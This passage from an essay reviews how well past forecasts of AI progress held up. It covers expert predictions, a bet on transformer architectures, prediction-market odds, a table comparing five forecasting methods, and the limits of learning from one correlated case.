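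Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of famous researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that no robot would put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any, and the other said that no system would reach 80% or 90% on the Winograd schemas. Both answers seem to have been right, although Yudkowsky told the story to show how little the panel could predict. The two years ran out around the end of 2018. GPT-2 scored only 70.7% in February 2019, and language models passed 90% later that year. Researchers who understood the field could apparently see about two years ahead, which is close to the limit Yudkowsky suggested.

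His main prediction has held so far. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, two forecasters who follow AI closely gave very different odds of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put them above 50% and Ege Erdil at about 20%. But the prediction was safe, since one well-known dissenter is enough to keep it true. His more interesting claim was that people would go on feeling unable to act. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that either probability is high enough to need a serious plan, so at least these two no longer need to agree on the date to agree on preparing.

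Yudkowsky expected the last sceptics to object that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a sensible conversation. AI now does both, and sceptics question its reliability and judgement instead. This shift fits his view that each sign would be open to argument. It would also fit if the sceptics were right and something important were still missing, so we can't tell from it whether they are.

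### A wager and a change of forecast

Jonathan Frankle has bet Sasha Rush, a fellow machine learning researcher, that a "Transformer-like" model will hold the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Manifold's play-money market on the bet, *Is attention all you need?*, put Frankle's chance of winning at 64% in April 2026. A Metaculus forecast with 19 forecasters had put the chance of much the same outcome at 98% in October 2025. The Manifold forecast will score 0.13 if Frankle wins and 0.41 if he loses, and the Metaculus forecast will score 0.0004 or 0.96.

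The gap between two crowds with access to the same evidence is surprising, and may reflect thin trading or doubts about the word "like". Several rival designs are mathematically close to the transformer, and leading companies publish little about what their models contain, so the judges may have trouble deciding even if the benchmarks are clear. One trader stopped betting against the transformer after deciding that researchers would spend the next few years on better reinforcement learning instead of new architectures. A win for Frankle would therefore show that the 2017 architecture lasted, but not that the method stayed the same or that it will be enough for AGI.

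Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind is a good example of a forecast based on informed intuition. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote on 13 November that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his view over three months, after debating the question and watching AI improve in fields where a computer can check the answers. He thought AI research would probably go the same way.

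Patel still holds his old reasons. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) repeats that today's models lack basic abilities to learn, and that it is naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work. His new forecast depends on AI speeding up the research that would supply these abilities, so it is as much a forecast of a change of method as of scaling. It could fail if research turns out to need the kind of judgement that computers can't check.

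The change may also be smaller than it sounds. In July 2025 Patel gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to Limitless Podcast. If the chance was the same every year, that implied about 29% by the end of 2030. Raising that to 50% would take only evidence that is two and a half times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. The comparison is inexact because the new prediction is about superintelligence, which is harder than AGI, and Patel gave no probability for it. But it does have a deadline, which many of the statements from 2016–2019 did not.

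### The five methods compared

| Method | What it got right | What it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating computing power | Cotra's trends in spending and prices | Her figure for algorithms; OpenAI's 2018 curve, which broke almost at once |
| Asking experts | How many narrow tasks AI would manage by 2026 | Which tasks, and above all the dates for mathematics |
| Arguing from theory that a method must fail | Marcus and Mitchell on reliability | Chollet on writing programs; LeCun on learning from text |
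| Trusting researchers' intuition | Sutskever and Amodei on the value of large networks | Sutskever's dates and his faith in simulated worlds |
| Declining to forecast | Avoided false precision | Aaronson's assumption that ignorance meant little would change |

Extrapolation worked for quantities that companies control, such as how much they spend. It could not have shown in 2017 that companies should spend the money on predicting text, because a curve of total computation looks the same whichever method the computation is used for. The researchers' intuition did better on the choice of method, but outsiders could not know whose intuition to trust, and most of the evidence for that intuition became public only after it had proved right.

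Theoretical arguments failed most often when critics saw that existing networks could not do something and concluded that no amount of data would help. Pearl's argument held up better because it rested on a theorem with stated assumptions, so readers could see which assumption did not apply to text written by people. Declining to forecast is honest when no decision depends on the forecast, but funders and researchers still had to choose what to pursue, and each choice implied some estimate of the odds.

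### How much one case can teach

The record contains thousands of forecasts, but they count as only one case because they all concern the same change, from the many specialised networks of 2016 to the general language models of the 2020s. Suppose that betting on larger versions of the leading method is right in either 70% or 50% of disputes about a change of method, and that both rates seem equally likely beforehand. One success raises the probability of the 70% rate from 50% to just 58%.

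The forecasters were not independent either. They read the same papers and one another's predictions. If n people's errors have an average correlation of r, their average is about as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.2, the 352 researchers in the 2016 survey would count as about five. During the XPT the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while that of the AI experts grew by 35%. The superforecasters' agreement on 2060 may therefore owe as much to discussion as to evidence. There is an old joke that AI is always 30 years away, and Cotra's median was about 30 years away when she published it.

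Hindsight affects the post-mortems too. Alexander could identify algorithmic progress as the weak point because he knew the measured figure. The blogger Nostalgebraist had noticed in 2022 that Cotra based her estimate of that progress on one paper about image classifiers. But the point appeared only as an aside in an argument about Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and faster chips, so a reader at the time would have had little reason to pick it out. The most important outcome is also still unknown. If language models stall in 2028, Cotra's date and several of the sceptics will look sensible again.

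A few lessons are still well supported. Surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 and the XPT all showed that a change of wording can move experts' answers by decades or make them inconsistent, so a single date from a survey deserves little confidence. Critics who said that networks could never learn a particular language task from more data were wrong often enough that such claims now need a stated mechanism. Publishing the separate inputs to a forecast is also useful, because it let Crox find Cotra's error without waiting for AGI.

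Other lessons are only tentative. People close to the work may notice a promising method before outsiders do, but insiders who were wrong attracted less attention. Measured trends may beat individual judgement over two or three years, though the evidence comes mostly from questions about things that change slowly. Forecasters may also underestimate new algorithms because they measure progress on tasks that older algorithms could already do. This is a plausible explanation for Cotra's mistake and the chess results, and is worth testing in other fields.

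Driverless cars, household robots and the ten-fold yearly growth in hardware that Sutskever predicted all lagged behind forecasts, so AI does not always arrive sooner than experts expect. Forecasters who were right about large networks in 2017 may still be wrong about AGI, which may depend on different abilities. The record gives no grounds for putting a year on the next change of method, so someone planning around that change would do better to prepare for several dates than to look for the forecaster who knows the right one.
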